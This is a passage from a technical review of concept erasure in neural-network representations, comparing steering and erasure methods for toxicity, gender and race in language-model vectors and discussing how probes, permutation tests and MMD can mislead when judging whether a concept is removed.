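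where s is the original concept value, s′ is the target and β sets the strength. Suppose the decoder loses the same detail r under both labels. It then outputs X − r for the original label and X* − r for the target, where X* is the ideal converted vector. Subtracting the outputs cancels r, and with β = 1 the formula gives X* exactly. Errors that differ between the labels do not cancel.

The toxicity test always used toxic as s and non-toxic as s′, which avoided having to classify each vector during generation. The table compares this residual form with activation addition, which adds a fixed vector, and with Singh and colleagues' mean-and-covariance map. Topicality is the similarity between the prompt and its continuation.

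| Method and strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Topicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0.163 | 3.44 | 0.387 |
| Activation addition, 1 | 0.076 | 4.03 | 0.335 |
| Mean-and-covariance map, 0.5 | 0.078 | 3.94 | 0.351 |
| Residual form, β = 1 | 0.074 | 3.81 | 0.352 |
| Activation addition, 1.5 | 0.047 | 4.98 | 0.301 |
| Mean-and-covariance map, 0.9 | 0.034 | 5.28 | 0.302 |
| Residual form, β = 2 | 0.037 | 4.77 | 0.303 |
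| Activation addition, 2 | 0.029 | 6.60 | 0.264 |
| Mean-and-covariance map, 1.25 | 0.018 | 7.66 | 0.266 |
| Residual form, β = 3 | 0.018 | 6.86 | 0.263 |

At similar topicality, the residual form usually gave a slightly better combination of low toxicity and low perplexity. Generation is sensitive to small numerical changes. Moving the unmodified model to another type of processor changed 232 of 1,000 continuations, so Simai and colleagues compared methods only between runs on the same processor.

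The residual form also fixed the problem for gender. The researchers trained an autoencoder on 50,000 vectors from Llama-2-7B and counted gendered words in Llama's continuations of biographies. Target preference is the share of cases in which the model gave words of the target gender more probability than words of the original gender at the first changed vector.

| Method | Profession accuracy | Target preference | Words of target / original gender | Perplexity |
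|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 56.2% | n/a | 27 / 13 | 2.28 |
| Full replacement | 49.5% | 99.2% | 8 / 0 | 8.97 |
| Residual form, β = 1 | 56.1% | 89.5% | 39 / 0 | 2.46 |
| Residual form, β = 1.5 | 56.0% | 94.8% | 51 / 0 | 2.65 |
| Activation addition | 56.2% | 92.6% | 32 / 3 | 2.36 |
| Mean-and-covariance map | 54.4% | 90.2% | 109 / 0 | 3.53 |

Full replacement changed the model's preference most reliably but lowered profession accuracy by almost seven points. The residual form kept nearly all the profession information, and its continuations contained no words of the original gender. Activation addition produced slightly more natural text but left three words of the original gender.

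The residual form adds the original vector back, so information about the original concept can remain even if Z contains none. Full replacement passes everything through Z, but it did not completely erase the concept in these models either. New probes recovered the original gender from 63.3% of the fully replaced Llama-2 vectors, down from 78.1% of the untouched ones. For toxicity in Qwen, the figure fell from 86.8% to 77.1%, where chance is 50% and the prompt's topic alone is enough to reach 71.4%.

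## How can one tell whether the concept is really gone?

A concept is fully erased only if no possible predictor can recover it from the vectors, but researchers can test only a few. If a probe recovers the concept, the erasure is incomplete. If every probe fails, the vectors may be independent of the concept, or the probes may not be good enough to find it.

### Adversaries that stop seeing the concept

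Elazar and Goldberg (2018) gave an early warning in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained a recurrent network to classify tweets while training a small neural network, the adversary, to predict a demographic attribute from the recurrent network's internal vector. The recurrent network received the adversary's gradient with its sign reversed, so each update made the attribute harder for the adversary to predict.

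For race on the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy after 50 passes over the data was 49.0%, where chance is 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets. It reached 56.0%. The other combinations of task and attribute gave similar results, with the adversary always near 50%:

| Task and attribute | New classifier, ordinary training | New classifier, adversarial training |
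|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

*TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026), a paper on removing gender and ethnicity from face-recognition vectors, describes a likely reason why a classifier trained afterwards can find an attribute that the adversary missed. The encoder can move the attribute into directions that the adversary no longer uses. The adversary has to adapt to vectors that change at every training step, while the later classifier trains on fixed ones. *TEMPER* therefore also trains its adversary on vectors stored from earlier steps.

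Elazar and Goldberg also ruled out the possibility that the encoder had removed the concept only from the tweets it was trained on. When they trained new classifiers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the rest, the classifiers still predicted the concept with 58% to 64% accuracy. Giving the adversary a larger network or more weight did not help consistently. Using five adversaries at once lowered the accuracy of predicting race to 54.8% on the sentiment task, but with ten the network could not learn the task at all.

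MMD and HSIC penalties need no adversary, so they avoid the cycle in which the encoder and adversary keep adapting to each other. But their witness function is optimal only for the chosen kernel, so an eraser trained with such a penalty still needs testing with new classifiers, which may recover the concept.

A probe that recovers the concept can also mislead. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) repeated the mention experiments in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* and found that the classifier that recovered the attribute did poorly on new tweets, whether from the same source or elsewhere. They concluded that it relied on correlations specific to one sample. Elazar and Goldberg had tested on 166,000 unseen tweets, and accuracy rose to 59.7%, but that was for the sentiment task.

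Tweets by the same person in both the training and the test data could produce such correlations, because a classifier could identify the person and predict the label from that. Öztürk and colleagues, whose gender and age labels covered only 436 Twitter users, therefore test their classifiers only on people absent from the training data.

### Probes that fail to train

Akbari and colleagues found a much larger gap between probes when they tested the single-round version of Obliviator with four hidden layers. Neural probes predicted gender from its output at chance level, but a support vector machine (SVM), which builds its boundary from kernel scores, reached about 80% on the same vectors.

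Akbari and colleagues then reduced the dimension of the vectors with Obliviator's eigenvalue step and trained the neural probes again. This time the probes did about as well as the SVM. Reducing the dimension cannot add information, because the shorter vectors are computed from the longer ones. The researchers conclude that the neural probes had failed earlier because they were hard to train on the original output.

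In one of Öztürk and colleagues' experiments, a linear classifier and a neural network predicted gender from transformed face vectors with 50.8% and 50.0% accuracy, where chance is 50%. But a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns each vector the most common label among the vectors closest to it, reached 64.3%. The vectors therefore still contained information about gender, even though they had become almost useless for recognising faces. With the threshold set to accept one in a thousand pairs of different people, the system recognised 0.4% of pairs showing the same person, down from 97.6%.

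A nearest-neighbour test can miss a concept that a linear classifier detects. In the 513-coordinate example, a threshold on the gender coordinate classifies every point correctly, but that coordinate contributes only 0.2% of the average squared distance between points. A vector's nearest neighbours therefore share its gender label hardly more often than chance.

### Probe protocols

Published leakage figures depend on which probes the researchers train and which of the resulting accuracies they report.

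| Researchers | Probes for the concept | Figure reported |
|---|---|---|
| Saillenfest and Lemberger | scikit-learn neural network | average of five runs, plus description length |
| Akbari and colleagues | network with two hidden layers, three restarts; Gaussian SVM, seven settings | highest of the ten |
| Simai and colleagues | network with five hidden layers, three restarts | highest of the three |
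| Öztürk and colleagues | linear classifier, neural network, SVM, nearest neighbours | highest of the four types |

Simai and colleagues point out that a weaker probe makes erasure look better than it is, and that much earlier work used as the probe the default neural network in the software library scikit-learn, which has one hidden layer of 100 units. Averaging over runs also makes erasure look better than it is, because an adversary can keep the best classifier and discard the others.

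Taking the highest of several test accuracies slightly exaggerates leakage, since one probe may be lucky. With 100,000 test biographies, about the number in Saillenfest and Lemberger's split, luck changes an accuracy by about 0.16 points, so one point above chance is clear evidence of leakage. With 5,000 test examples, luck changes it by about 0.7 points, so a one-point excess could be noise.

The results also depend on which training run of the eraser is reported. Akbari and colleagues report the run with the worst trade-off curve. Simai and colleagues train each configuration with five random seeds and report the run with the best trade-off between utility and leakage, which favours runs where the probes happened to do badly.

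Simai and colleagues also tried three further types of probe on the autoencoder's erased vectors:

| Probe | Biographies, gender (chance 53.7%) | DIAL-Mention, race (chance 50.1%) | DIAL-Sentiment, race (chance 63.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with four layers | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Gaussian SVM | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

They describe the five-layer network in their main results as the strongest probe in their search, and say that the main conclusions do not depend on that choice. But no type of probe did best on all three datasets. On DIAL-Mention, nearest neighbours found more than twice as much leakage above chance as the four-layer network, so someone who tested only neural networks would have called this erasure nearly complete.

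The adversary's training data can matter as much as the type of probe. Öztürk and colleagues normally trained their classifiers on one collection of face images and tested them on another. When they instead trained on half the people in the test collection and tested on the other half, accuracy at predicting ethnicity for one of their settings rose from 36.2% to 53.4% (chance is 25%).

Akbari and colleagues also look at a probe's accuracy on its own training data. If a flexible network cannot fit even the labels it was trained on, this suggests the two genders' vectors overlap. On the biographies, the training accuracy of a network with five hidden layers fell almost to chance as Obliviator progressed.

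Poor fit to the training data is a useful but ambiguous sign that the concept is gone. A network that is hard to train also fits badly, as probably happened with the four-layer encoder. Conversely, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest vector fits any set of distinct training points perfectly, even when the vectors are independent of the concept. Akbari and colleagues acknowledge that the probe's flexibility must be chosen carefully.

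Saillenfest and Lemberger supplement accuracy with description length. Overfitting distorts this measure, as described earlier, and it can also rank methods in the opposite order from accuracy. A longer code is supposed to mean better erasure, and on the GloVe words, standard LEOPARD with 75 dimensions had a longer code than FaRM (26.2 kilobits against 25.3). But a probe distinguished male-biased from female-biased words more accurately after LEOPARD (57.3%) than after FaRM (52.7%).

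### Maps that hide a concept without removing it

An invertible map applied to every vector can make a particular probe fail, but it cannot change the accuracy of the best possible classifier, which could undo the map and then classify the vectors as before.

Simai and colleagues demonstrated this with the toxicity vectors from Qwen2.5-7B. After the affine mean-and-covariance map of Singh and colleagues, new probes predicted toxicity with 71.3% accuracy, about what the prompt's topic alone allows, so the map appeared to have removed everything else. When the researchers applied the map's inverse and trained the probes again, accuracy was 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for untouched vectors. Before the inversion, the map appeared to erase more than the autoencoder did, but accuracy on the autoencoder's fully converted vectors stayed at 77.1% because they pass through a shorter code and have no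 inverse to apply.

One face-recognition method relies on such hiding. It cuts each stored vector into blocks, shuffles them, and realigns them when comparing two vectors. Shuffling makes the concept harder for ordinary classifiers to detect, but it deletes no information. In some settings, Öztürk and colleagues recovered the block order using a statistical model of unshuffled vectors, and leakage then came within 11 points of its original level.

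A test should assume an attacker who knows the erasure method. The simplest precaution is to rescale every coordinate to unit variance before training a probe, which undoes any uneven shrinking. Öztürk and colleagues rescale the adversary's inputs this way during training, because their encoder could otherwise make the adversary fail just by crowding all the vectors together.

### Why plots mislead

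Papers on erasure often include two-dimensional plots of the vectors before and after erasure, coloured by concept. Saillenfest and Lemberger offer such plots, made with t-SNE, as qualitative evidence that the gender groups become indistinguishable. t-SNE and the similar method UMAP are designed to keep neighbouring vectors close together, but a two-dimensional plot cannot preserve all the distances between vectors that have hundreds of dimensions. Akbari and colleagues reject both as evidence because the methods often distort distances and the separation between clusters.

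A plot based on neighbours also misses whatever barely affects distance, such as the gender coordinate in the 513-coordinate example.

Even without this distortion, people can miss patterns in a plot that a classifier can detect. Akbari and colleagues plotted biographies of professors and physicians after Obliviator had reduced each vector to three numbers, so the plot left nothing out. They describe the genders within each profession as indistinguishable, but a probe at that stage still predicted gender with about 60% accuracy. If 60% of the points in one region are blue and 60% in the next are red, both regions look mixed, but guessing the majority color in each region is right 60% of the time.

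### Testing independence directly

A permutation test asks whether the measured dependence is larger than chance would produce, without training a classifier. For HSIC it works as follows.

1. Compute HSIC between the erased vectors and their concept labels on held-out data.
2. Shuffle the labels among the vectors and compute HSIC again.
3. Repeat the shuffle several hundred times.
4. Count how often a shuffled value is at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value. If it is below 5%, reject independence.

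If the vectors and labels are independent, the real pairing is one more random pairing, so its HSIC is equally likely to have any rank among the HSIC values of the shuffled pairings. The usual estimate of HSIC is biased upward, but this doesn't invalidate the comparison because the shuffled values are biased too.

The running example shows how much the test result depends on sample size. In a sample of eight points, class A is at −1, −1, +1 and +1 and all four class B points are at 0, so a point's position fully determines its class. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, HSIC is 0.044. Of the 70 ways to assign the labels, 14 give a value at least this large, so the p-value is 0.20 and the test does not reject independence. With sixteen points in the same proportions, the dependence and HSIC are unchanged, but only 142 of 12,870 assignments give a value at least this large, so the p-value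 falls to 0.011.

Simai and colleagues ran this test on their autoencoder's vectors with 500 shuffles and exact kernel scores. For each sample size, they used 20 subsamples that shared no points. The table gives the number of subsamples in which the test rejected independence.

| Vectors | 1,000 points | 2,000 points | 5,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL-Mention, original BERT | 20 | 20 | 20 |
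| DIAL-Mention, erased | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| DIAL-Sentiment, original BERT | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| DIAL-Sentiment, erased | 0 | 4 | 10 |

If the data were independent, 20 tests at the 5% level would produce about one rejection on average, and four or more only 1.6% of the time. Thirteen rejections would be practically impossible, so some dependence remained. But it was much weaker than before, since HSIC on held-out data fell by a factor of at least 84 on DIAL-Mention and 67 on DIAL-Sentiment.

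If Simai and colleagues had stopped at 1,000 points, the concept would have seemed completely erased. Chance variation in HSIC shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, so with five times as many points the test can detect an HSIC about a fifth as large. Failing to reject independence therefore shows only that any dependence is too small to detect with that sample.

A representation with a small HSIC can still leak the concept. On DIAL-Mention, the nearest-neighbour probe scored about seven points above chance, although none of the permutation tests on 1,000 data points had detected dependence. The permutation test checks on new data whether training lowered HSIC, but it uses a Gaussian kernel, as the training penalty does, so it can miss the same fine differences that the penalty missed.

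### A small MMD with 82% accuracy

An example on a circle shows how far accuracy and MMD can diverge. Let x be an angle, let the two classes be equally common, and let their densities be

class A: (1 + cos wx)/2π

class B: (1 − cos wx)/2π,

where w is a whole number. With w = 1, class A gathers on one side of the circle and class B on the other. With w = 5, the circle divides into ten arcs in which A and B alternate as the more common class.

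The best classifier predicts A wherever cos wx is positive and B elsewhere. Its accuracy is ½(1 + average of |cos wx|). That average is 2/π for every w, so the accuracy is always ½ + 1/π, or about 82%.

MMD behaves differently. A kernel that depends only on the angle between two points can be written as a sum of cosines,

k(x, x′) = a₀ + a₁ cos(x − x′) + a₂ cos 2(x − x′) + …

The two densities differ by cos(wx)/π. When this difference enters the formula for MMD², every term of the kernel except the one with frequency w integrates to zero, and what remains is

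MMD² = a_w.

For a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 wrapped around the circle, a_w = √(2/π) · exp(−w²/2).

| w | Best accuracy | MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.11 |
| 3 | 82% | 0.009 |
| 4 | 82% | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 82% | 0.000003 |

Every coefficient is positive, so the kernel is characteristic and MMD is never exactly zero here. But a large enough w brings MMD² below any positive threshold while accuracy stays at 82%. Once neighbouring arcs are narrower than the kernel's bandwidth, the kernel averages over them and the classes nearly cancel out.

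If kernel scores never exceed 1 and the classes are equally common, some classifier has an accuracy of at least 50% plus a quarter of the MMD. A large MMD therefore proves leakage, but leakage is still possible when the MMD is small.

The permutation test fails in the same way. With bandwidth 1 and w = 5, it would need more than a million points to detect the dependence reliably. A nearest-neighbour probe needs only a few hundred, because ten arcs are easy to learn. Narrowing the kernel's bandwidth to 0.2 would also help, raising MMD² to about 0.1. In hundreds of dimensions, however, a narrower bandwidth can hide a difference, as the 513-coordinate example showed.

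A small MMD limits accuracy only if we assume that the classes do not differ on a very fine scale. If the densities on the circle differed only in waves with w of 2 or less, an MMD² of 0.0001 would limit accuracy to about 51%, but it would set no limit if waves up to w = 5 were possible. Nobody knows the corresponding scale for text representations.

The example does not show that erased BERT vectors contain such stripes. LEOPARD's projection is unlikely to create them, since it averages over the directions it deletes and cannot make the classes alternate more finely than they already do. A nonlinear encoder, however, could create them by folding the space, and fine alternation lowers an HSIC penalty almost as much as real mixing does.

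Akbari and colleagues' four-layer encoder may have folded the classes together in this way. The SVM that recovered gender used a kernel equivalent to a bandwidth of about 0.22, whereas the median rule would give the penalty a bandwidth of roughly 1.4 for well-spread vectors of length 1. If the SVM received vectors of that length, it was sensitive to much finer differences than the penalty was. The experiment does not establish that folding occurred, because the neural probes' later recovery shows only that the information was present in a form that had been hard for them to learn.

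## Which method removes the most and loses the least in the same test?

Saillenfest and Lemberger report that cascaded LEOPARD lowered gender accuracy on BERT biographies to 55.9% and kept profession accuracy at 65.5%. When Simai and colleagues ran supervised Obliviator on the same dataset, it kept only about 61% profession accuracy at roughly the same gender accuracy, even though it had access to the profession labels. These results don't establish that LEOPARD is the better eraser, because Saillenfest and Lemberger tested it with a smaller probe, which may have missed gender information that the other team's probe would have found. To rank the two erasers, one team would have to run both on the same vectors and test them with the same probes.

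### Differences in protocol

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 compare nonlinear erasers on the biographies, and they differ in almost every choice that affects the scores.

| | Saillenfest and Lemberger | Akbari and colleagues | Simai and colleagues | Avitan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the concept | scikit-learn network, one hidden layer | networks with two hidden layers, and SVMs | network with five hidden layers | small network, 200 training steps |
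| Biographies | 399,423, of which 65% for training | one split for frozen BERT, another for fine-tuned BERT | a single split | 12,000, of which 7,200 for training |
| Encoder | frozen BERT | BERT frozen and fine-tuned, three others frozen | four frozen models | middle layer of 13 frozen models |
| Task labels during erasure | no | with and without | only for supervised Obliviator | not for MANCE |
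| Result reported | average of five runs | worst run | best of five seeds | the round closest to chance within a damage limit |

Akbari and colleagues' appendix describes three runs per curve, while their main text mentions five. Simai and colleagues say they follow the same protocol, but they pick the best seed instead of the worst. They do this for every method, so their own comparison is consistent. However, comparing their autoencoder curve with the original Obliviator curve would mean comparing a best run with a worst one.

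A deeper probe does not always find more information about the concept. Akbari and colleagues also tried random forests and a network with five hidden layers of 128 units, the same size as the probe that Simai and colleagues later used. Their usual mix of shallower networks and SVMs found more gender information at the same profession accuracy, and so gave a lower trade-off curve.

### The autoencoder against earlier erasers

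Simai and colleagues ran their conditional autoencoder and both versions of Obliviator on biographies encoded by four frozen language models. The table compares the methods' profession accuracy when their gender accuracy is about the same (chance is 53.7%). The paper gives Obliviator's results as a range, except for BERT.

| Encoder | Gender accuracy | Profession, autoencoder | Profession, Obliviator | Profession, before erasure |
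|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56% unsupervised, 61% supervised | 80.5% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56% to 65% | not given |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50% to 70% | 84.8% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66% to 74% | 83.4% |

On BERT, the autoencoder kept 18 points more profession accuracy than unsupervised Obliviator and 13 points more than the supervised version. The unsupervised comparison is fairer because neither method uses profession labels. On the other three encoders, the autoencoder led the better Obliviator result by five to seven points. The LLaMA comparison was made with gender accuracy still nine points above chance, so it doesn't establish which method would do better near full erasure.

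The result on BERT does not depend on one classifier. Profession accuracy on the autoencoder's vectors was between 73.3% and 75.4% with a four-layer network, an SVM and a nearest-neighbour classifier. However, Simai and colleagues used these extra classifiers only on their own method.

They also tested LEOPARD, KRaM, FaRM, kSAL and INLP, and report that all five fell below the autoencoder's trade-off curve. Each either lost much more profession accuracy or left much more gender information. The paper plots these results without listing the accuracies. It shows each single-pass method as one point, which is harsh on a method like LEOPARD because users can adjust its rank.

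Akbari and colleagues found that the performance of FaRM and KRaM varied across encoders. On GPT-2 vectors, both lost nearly all the profession information. KRaM erased gender better on LLaMA vectors than on BERT, but still incompletely. On DeepSeek vectors, KRaM removed more gender information than on LLaMA but lost more profession accuracy, while FaRM kept somewhat more profession accuracy than on LLaMA. A ranking of these older methods on BERT alone may therefore not carry over to another model.

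The autoencoder's lead was smaller on tweets. On DIAL-Mention, it clearly beat unsupervised Obliviator but only matched the supervised version. On DIAL-Sentiment, it kept more sentiment accuracy than either version when little race information remained. Simai and colleagues also compared the methods at equal demographic parity, measured by the average gap between the two dialects' prediction rates. At a gap of about 0.03 on BERT vectors, sentiment accuracy was roughly 69% for the autoencoder, 67% for supervised Obliviator and 60% for unsupervised Obliviator.

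The autoencoder's two-point lead over supervised Obliviator is weak evidence, because its curves for the tweets have only two settings each and the choice of classifier changes accuracy by more than two points. Across the three extra probes, sentiment accuracy on the autoencoder's vectors ranged from 62.1% to 67.2%, where chance is 54.6%. The lead was larger when the researchers matched the methods on the gap in true-positive rates instead. At a gap of 0.04, the autoencoder kept about 70% and unsupervised Obliviator barely 60%, while supervised Obliviator never reached a gap that small.

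### Was Obliviator at its best?

The size of the autoencoder's lead depends on how well its inventors, Simai and colleagues, ran the competing methods. They gave Obliviator at most 15 long rounds, whereas the original procedure used many more short ones. More rounds give Obliviator more chances to rebuild the representation between encoders, so the two procedures may give different results.

Obliviator seems to have done worse on DeepSeek vectors in the later test than in the original one. Akbari and colleagues report only "mild degradation" of profession accuracy when supervised erasure was complete. In the later test, Obliviator lowered profession accuracy by almost 15 points, to about 70% at best, when gender accuracy was near 57%. The autoencoder lost between eight and nine points. If the original description is accurate and "mild" means a loss of about five points, supervised Obliviator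 would beat the autoencoder on this encoder.

Different probes could also explain part of the discrepancy, although Akbari and colleagues found less leakage on BERT with the five-layer network than with the original probes. Running the published Obliviator settings through the newer test would settle the question.

### Following a probe along the data

MANCE (manifold-aware concept erasure), which Avitan and colleagues published in July 2026, trains a probe to predict the concept and repeatedly edits the vectors to remove what the probe uses. It does not minimise MMD or HSIC. The method is based on the idea that vectors from real inputs lie on a manifold, a thin, curved region of the representation space, so edits that stay within this region should damage other information less than edits that leave it. Avitan and colleagues estimated that the region has between 34 and 53 dimensions for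 vectors used in their sycophancy experiments, while each vector has hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

Each round works as follows.

1. Compute the gradient of the probe's output for each vector. This is the direction in which a small change would affect the prediction most.
2. Find the vector's nearest neighbours among the original, unedited vectors, and compute the main directions in which those neighbours differ from one another.
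3. Keep only the part of the gradient that lies along these directions, and give more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary more.
4. Shift the vector along the resulting direction to reduce its component there, by no more than a tenth of its average distance to the neighbours.

MANCE runs for 60 rounds and trains a new probe every eight. MANCE+ applies LEACE first. MANCE++ applies LEACE and then deletes the two directions in which the class variances differ most, so the rounds act only on what remains after the means are matched and the largest differences in spread are removed. All three versions keep the original number of coordinates.

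MANCE took about eight minutes on data that Obliviator processed in less than half a minute. To erase a concept from a new vector, MANCE also has to search the original vectors for neighbours, so anyone who deploys it must keep vectors that still contain the concept.

### MANCE and Obliviator under equal limits on damage

Avitan and colleagues compared erasers in 119 settings. The 39 text settings combine 13 language models, from 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, with three concepts: gender, sycophancy and the safety of a response. The other 80 use face photographs, and their concepts are 40 attributes such as wearing lipstick.

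Each setting also has one or more control concepts, which the eraser should preserve. For gender, the control is profession. The researchers set four limits on how far accuracy on the controls could fall: 1, 3, 5 and 10 points. For each method and limit, they reported the round in which the probe came closest to chance without exceeding the limit. This measures how much of a concept a method can remove for a given loss of accuracy on the controls.

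The table gives the results on text. "At chance" means within half a point of chance. The second number in each pair is the number of settings in which the method stayed within the limit. IGBP is an older method that repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves the vectors towards the probe's decision boundary.

| Eraser | Mean leakage above chance, 1-point limit | At chance / within limit | Mean leakage above chance, 5-point limit | At chance / within limit |
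|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 / 38 | 18.6 | 5 / 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 7 / 38 | 13.7 | 8 / 39 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 4 / 37 | 9.4 | 4 / 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 / 39 | 4.0 | 13 / 39 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 13 / 35 | 1.8 | 24 / 39 |
| MANCE+ | 1.4 | 23 / 38 | 0.7 | 29 / 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 / 33 | 0.0 | 34 / 38 |

MANCE++ did best at the looser limit. At the tighter limit, the simpler MANCE+ had slightly lower leakage and stayed within the limit in five more settings. Even with 10 points of damage allowed, Obliviator left an average of 2.7 points of leakage and reached chance in 17 settings.

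MANCE++ and Obliviator differed most clearly on gender. When profession accuracy was allowed to fall by at most 5 points, MANCE++ brought the gender probe down to chance for 12 of the 13 language models, while Obliviator did so for none. With a 1-point limit, MANCE++ succeeded for three models and Obliviator again for none.

On photographs, the advantage of MANCE++ over Obliviator depended on how strict the limit was. In the harder half of these tests, the controls were the five attributes that correlate most with the one to remove. Under the 1-point limit, MANCE++ reached chance for 15 of 40 attributes and Obliviator for two. Under the 5-point limit the counts were 33 and 30, and under the 10-point limit they were 36 and 34. The two methods therefore differ little on these images if a loss of five points is acceptable.

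### Choosing the best round on the test data

The zeros for MANCE++ are less impressive than they look, because Avitan and colleagues used the test results to choose the round closest to chance. Each text setting has 2,400 test examples, so luck alone changes a probe's accuracy by about one point. If a method's true leakage were two points in every round and the errors were independent between rounds, at least one of 60 rounds would land within half a point of chance about 98% of the time. The errors are actually correlated because every round uses the same test examples, but choosing this way still favours methods with many rounds over one-step methods such as LEACE.

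Under the half-point rule, good erasure can also count as failure. For both Llama models, Mistral-7B and the smallest Qwen model, Obliviator left the safety probe 0.7 or 0.8 points below chance. None of the four counts as "at chance", although these differences are well within chance variation. The gender comparison doesn't have this problem because Obliviator's leakage there was often more than ten points.

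The paper also contradicts itself about how Obliviator fails. One table shows no leakage in any of the 39 text settings but has Obliviator within the 1-point limit in only 13, which would mean it erases the concept but damages too much else. Another table has it within the limit in all 39 settings but at chance in only 13, which would mean it does little damage but erases too little. The detailed results support the second table, since they list substantial gender leakage for Obliviator at the tightest limit.

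That leakage is surprisingly high. On Mistral-7B vectors, gender accuracy stayed 24.6 points above chance at every limit, although Akbari and colleagues had brought it close to chance on four other language models. This test used a small fraction of the usual training data and took its vectors from a middle layer. Either change could hurt an eraser that estimates dependence from the whole training set, especially with settings chosen for much more data.

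Avitan and colleagues tested whether staying near the original vectors helps by running a version of MANCE++ that follows the full gradient. It left between 6 and 10 points of leakage and exceeded the 1-point damage limit in 19 of the 39 text settings. They attribute the difference to the manifold constraint. But this version also uses one step size for all vectors instead of limiting each vector's step by the distance to its neighbours, so part of MANCE++'s advantage may come from better step sizes.

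MANCE does seem to work when added to other methods. Applying it after LEACE, INLP or IGBP under the 1-point limit reduced mean leakage from between 11 and 19 points to less than two.

### How far the rankings can be trusted

In both comparisons, the team that ran the test also developed the winning method. This need not be unfair, since researchers know their own method best and choose tests that suit its purpose. Results about other teams' methods are less prone to this problem. Avitan and colleagues had no stake in whether Obliviator beats LEACE, INLP and IGBP, and they found that it left less than half as much leakage on average as the best of the three. Three separate teams found that FaRM and KRaM trailed a newer method on biographies, but each team had designed the newer method it tested.

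Neither test compared the autoencoder with MANCE++. Simai and colleagues did not include MANCE in their October comparison, although it had been published three months earlier. Both tests included Obliviator, but its results can't be used to rank the other two methods against each other. It came within a few points of chance on gender in one test and stayed as much as 25 points above chance in the other, so it was much easier to beat in the second.

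For removing gender from biographies without profession labels, the evidence is strongest for the autoencoder. It leads by a wide margin on BERT, and Simai and colleagues found the same ranking on three other encoders. When task labels are available, it is still unclear whether the autoencoder or supervised Obliviator is better, particularly for tweets. MANCE++ is a reasonable candidate when there are few training examples and other concepts must stay almost intact, but the probe used to test it was weak and its best rounds were chosen using the test data.

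No team without its own eraser appears to have repeated any of these comparisons. Neither team tested methods that match distributions by optimal transport, which looks for the way to move one distribution onto another with the least total movement, or by flows, which chain many invertible steps. Neither tested the closest recent relative of these methods, *MUtE*, which moves every class towards the same normal distribution.

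## What decides how much task information is lost?

The erasers described so far lowered task accuracy by anywhere from under one point to almost 30. Even a perfect eraser would cause some of this loss, because independence requires it. The rest depends on the eraser, the labels it can use and the vectors it works on.

### The loss that independence requires

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower bound on the error of any method. Let Y be binary, and let r₀ and r₁ be the shares of the two groups with Y = 1. If Z is independent of S, a classifier that uses only Z predicts Y = 1 for the same share q of both groups. Each error changes the number of positive predictions by one, so the classifier must be wrong on at least a share |q − r₀| of the first group and |q − r₁| of the second. Therefore

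error₀ + error₁ ≥ |q − r₀| + |q − r₁| ≥ |r₀ − r₁|.

If the groups are equal in size, the overall error is the average of the two groups' errors, so it is at least half the difference between the rates. With rates of 80% and 20%, as in the skewed tweets described earlier, the error is at least 30%, so accuracy cannot exceed 70%.

The choice of q determines how the errors are split between the groups. At q = 50%, the best classifier is wrong on 30% of each group. At q = 80%, it makes no errors on the first group but is wrong on 60% of the second.

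For groups of unequal size, the lowest possible error is the smaller group's share of the data times the difference between the groups' rates of Y. If the second group makes up only 10% of the data, the highest possible accuracy rises to 94%, but a classifier that reaches it makes all its errors on that group. Zhao and Gordon point out that looking only at overall error can miss this. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) contrasts independence with accuracy parity, which requires only equal error rates across groups and therefore allows a perfect classifier even when their rates of Y differ.

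Incomplete erasure raises the ceiling on task accuracy. Zhao and Gordon prove that the two errors then add up to at least |r₀ − r₁| minus the total variation distance between the class-conditional distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same region. For groups of equal size, it is twice the accuracy of the best possible probe, minus 1. If that probe is 55% accurate, the distance is 0.1, and the ceiling in the 80/20 example rises from 70% to 75%. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) derives the full optimal trade-off between fairness and predictive signal, and shows that the difference in rates determines its slope.

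*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* states that an eraser that keeps u bits of information about X must leak at least u − H(X | S) bits about S. An eraser that leaks nothing can therefore keep at most H(X | S) bits, the limit described earlier. For a binary concept, this is at most one bit less than the original vector contains, but that bit can be the entire answer to a yes-or-no task. The paper also reports that in controlled tests, existing erasers either left much of the concept in place or destroyed all the other information.

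### When classifiers already make more errors than the bound requires

Zhao and Gordon tested their theory on census data, predicting whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. In the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women did, so if the representation is independent of gender, the error rates for men and women must add up to at least 0.197. They trained a network against an adversary that tried to predict gender from the network's internal vectors.

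| Weight of the adversary | Accuracy | Difference in prediction rates | Sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 0.189 | 0.275 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 0.032 | 0.295 |
| 50 | 79.9% | 0.028 | 0.360 |

Even without an adversary, the errors exceeded the bound. A weight of 5 removed most of the difference in prediction rates and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Raising the weight to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points but reduced the difference by only 0.004, so coming close to parity on this task did not require the further loss.

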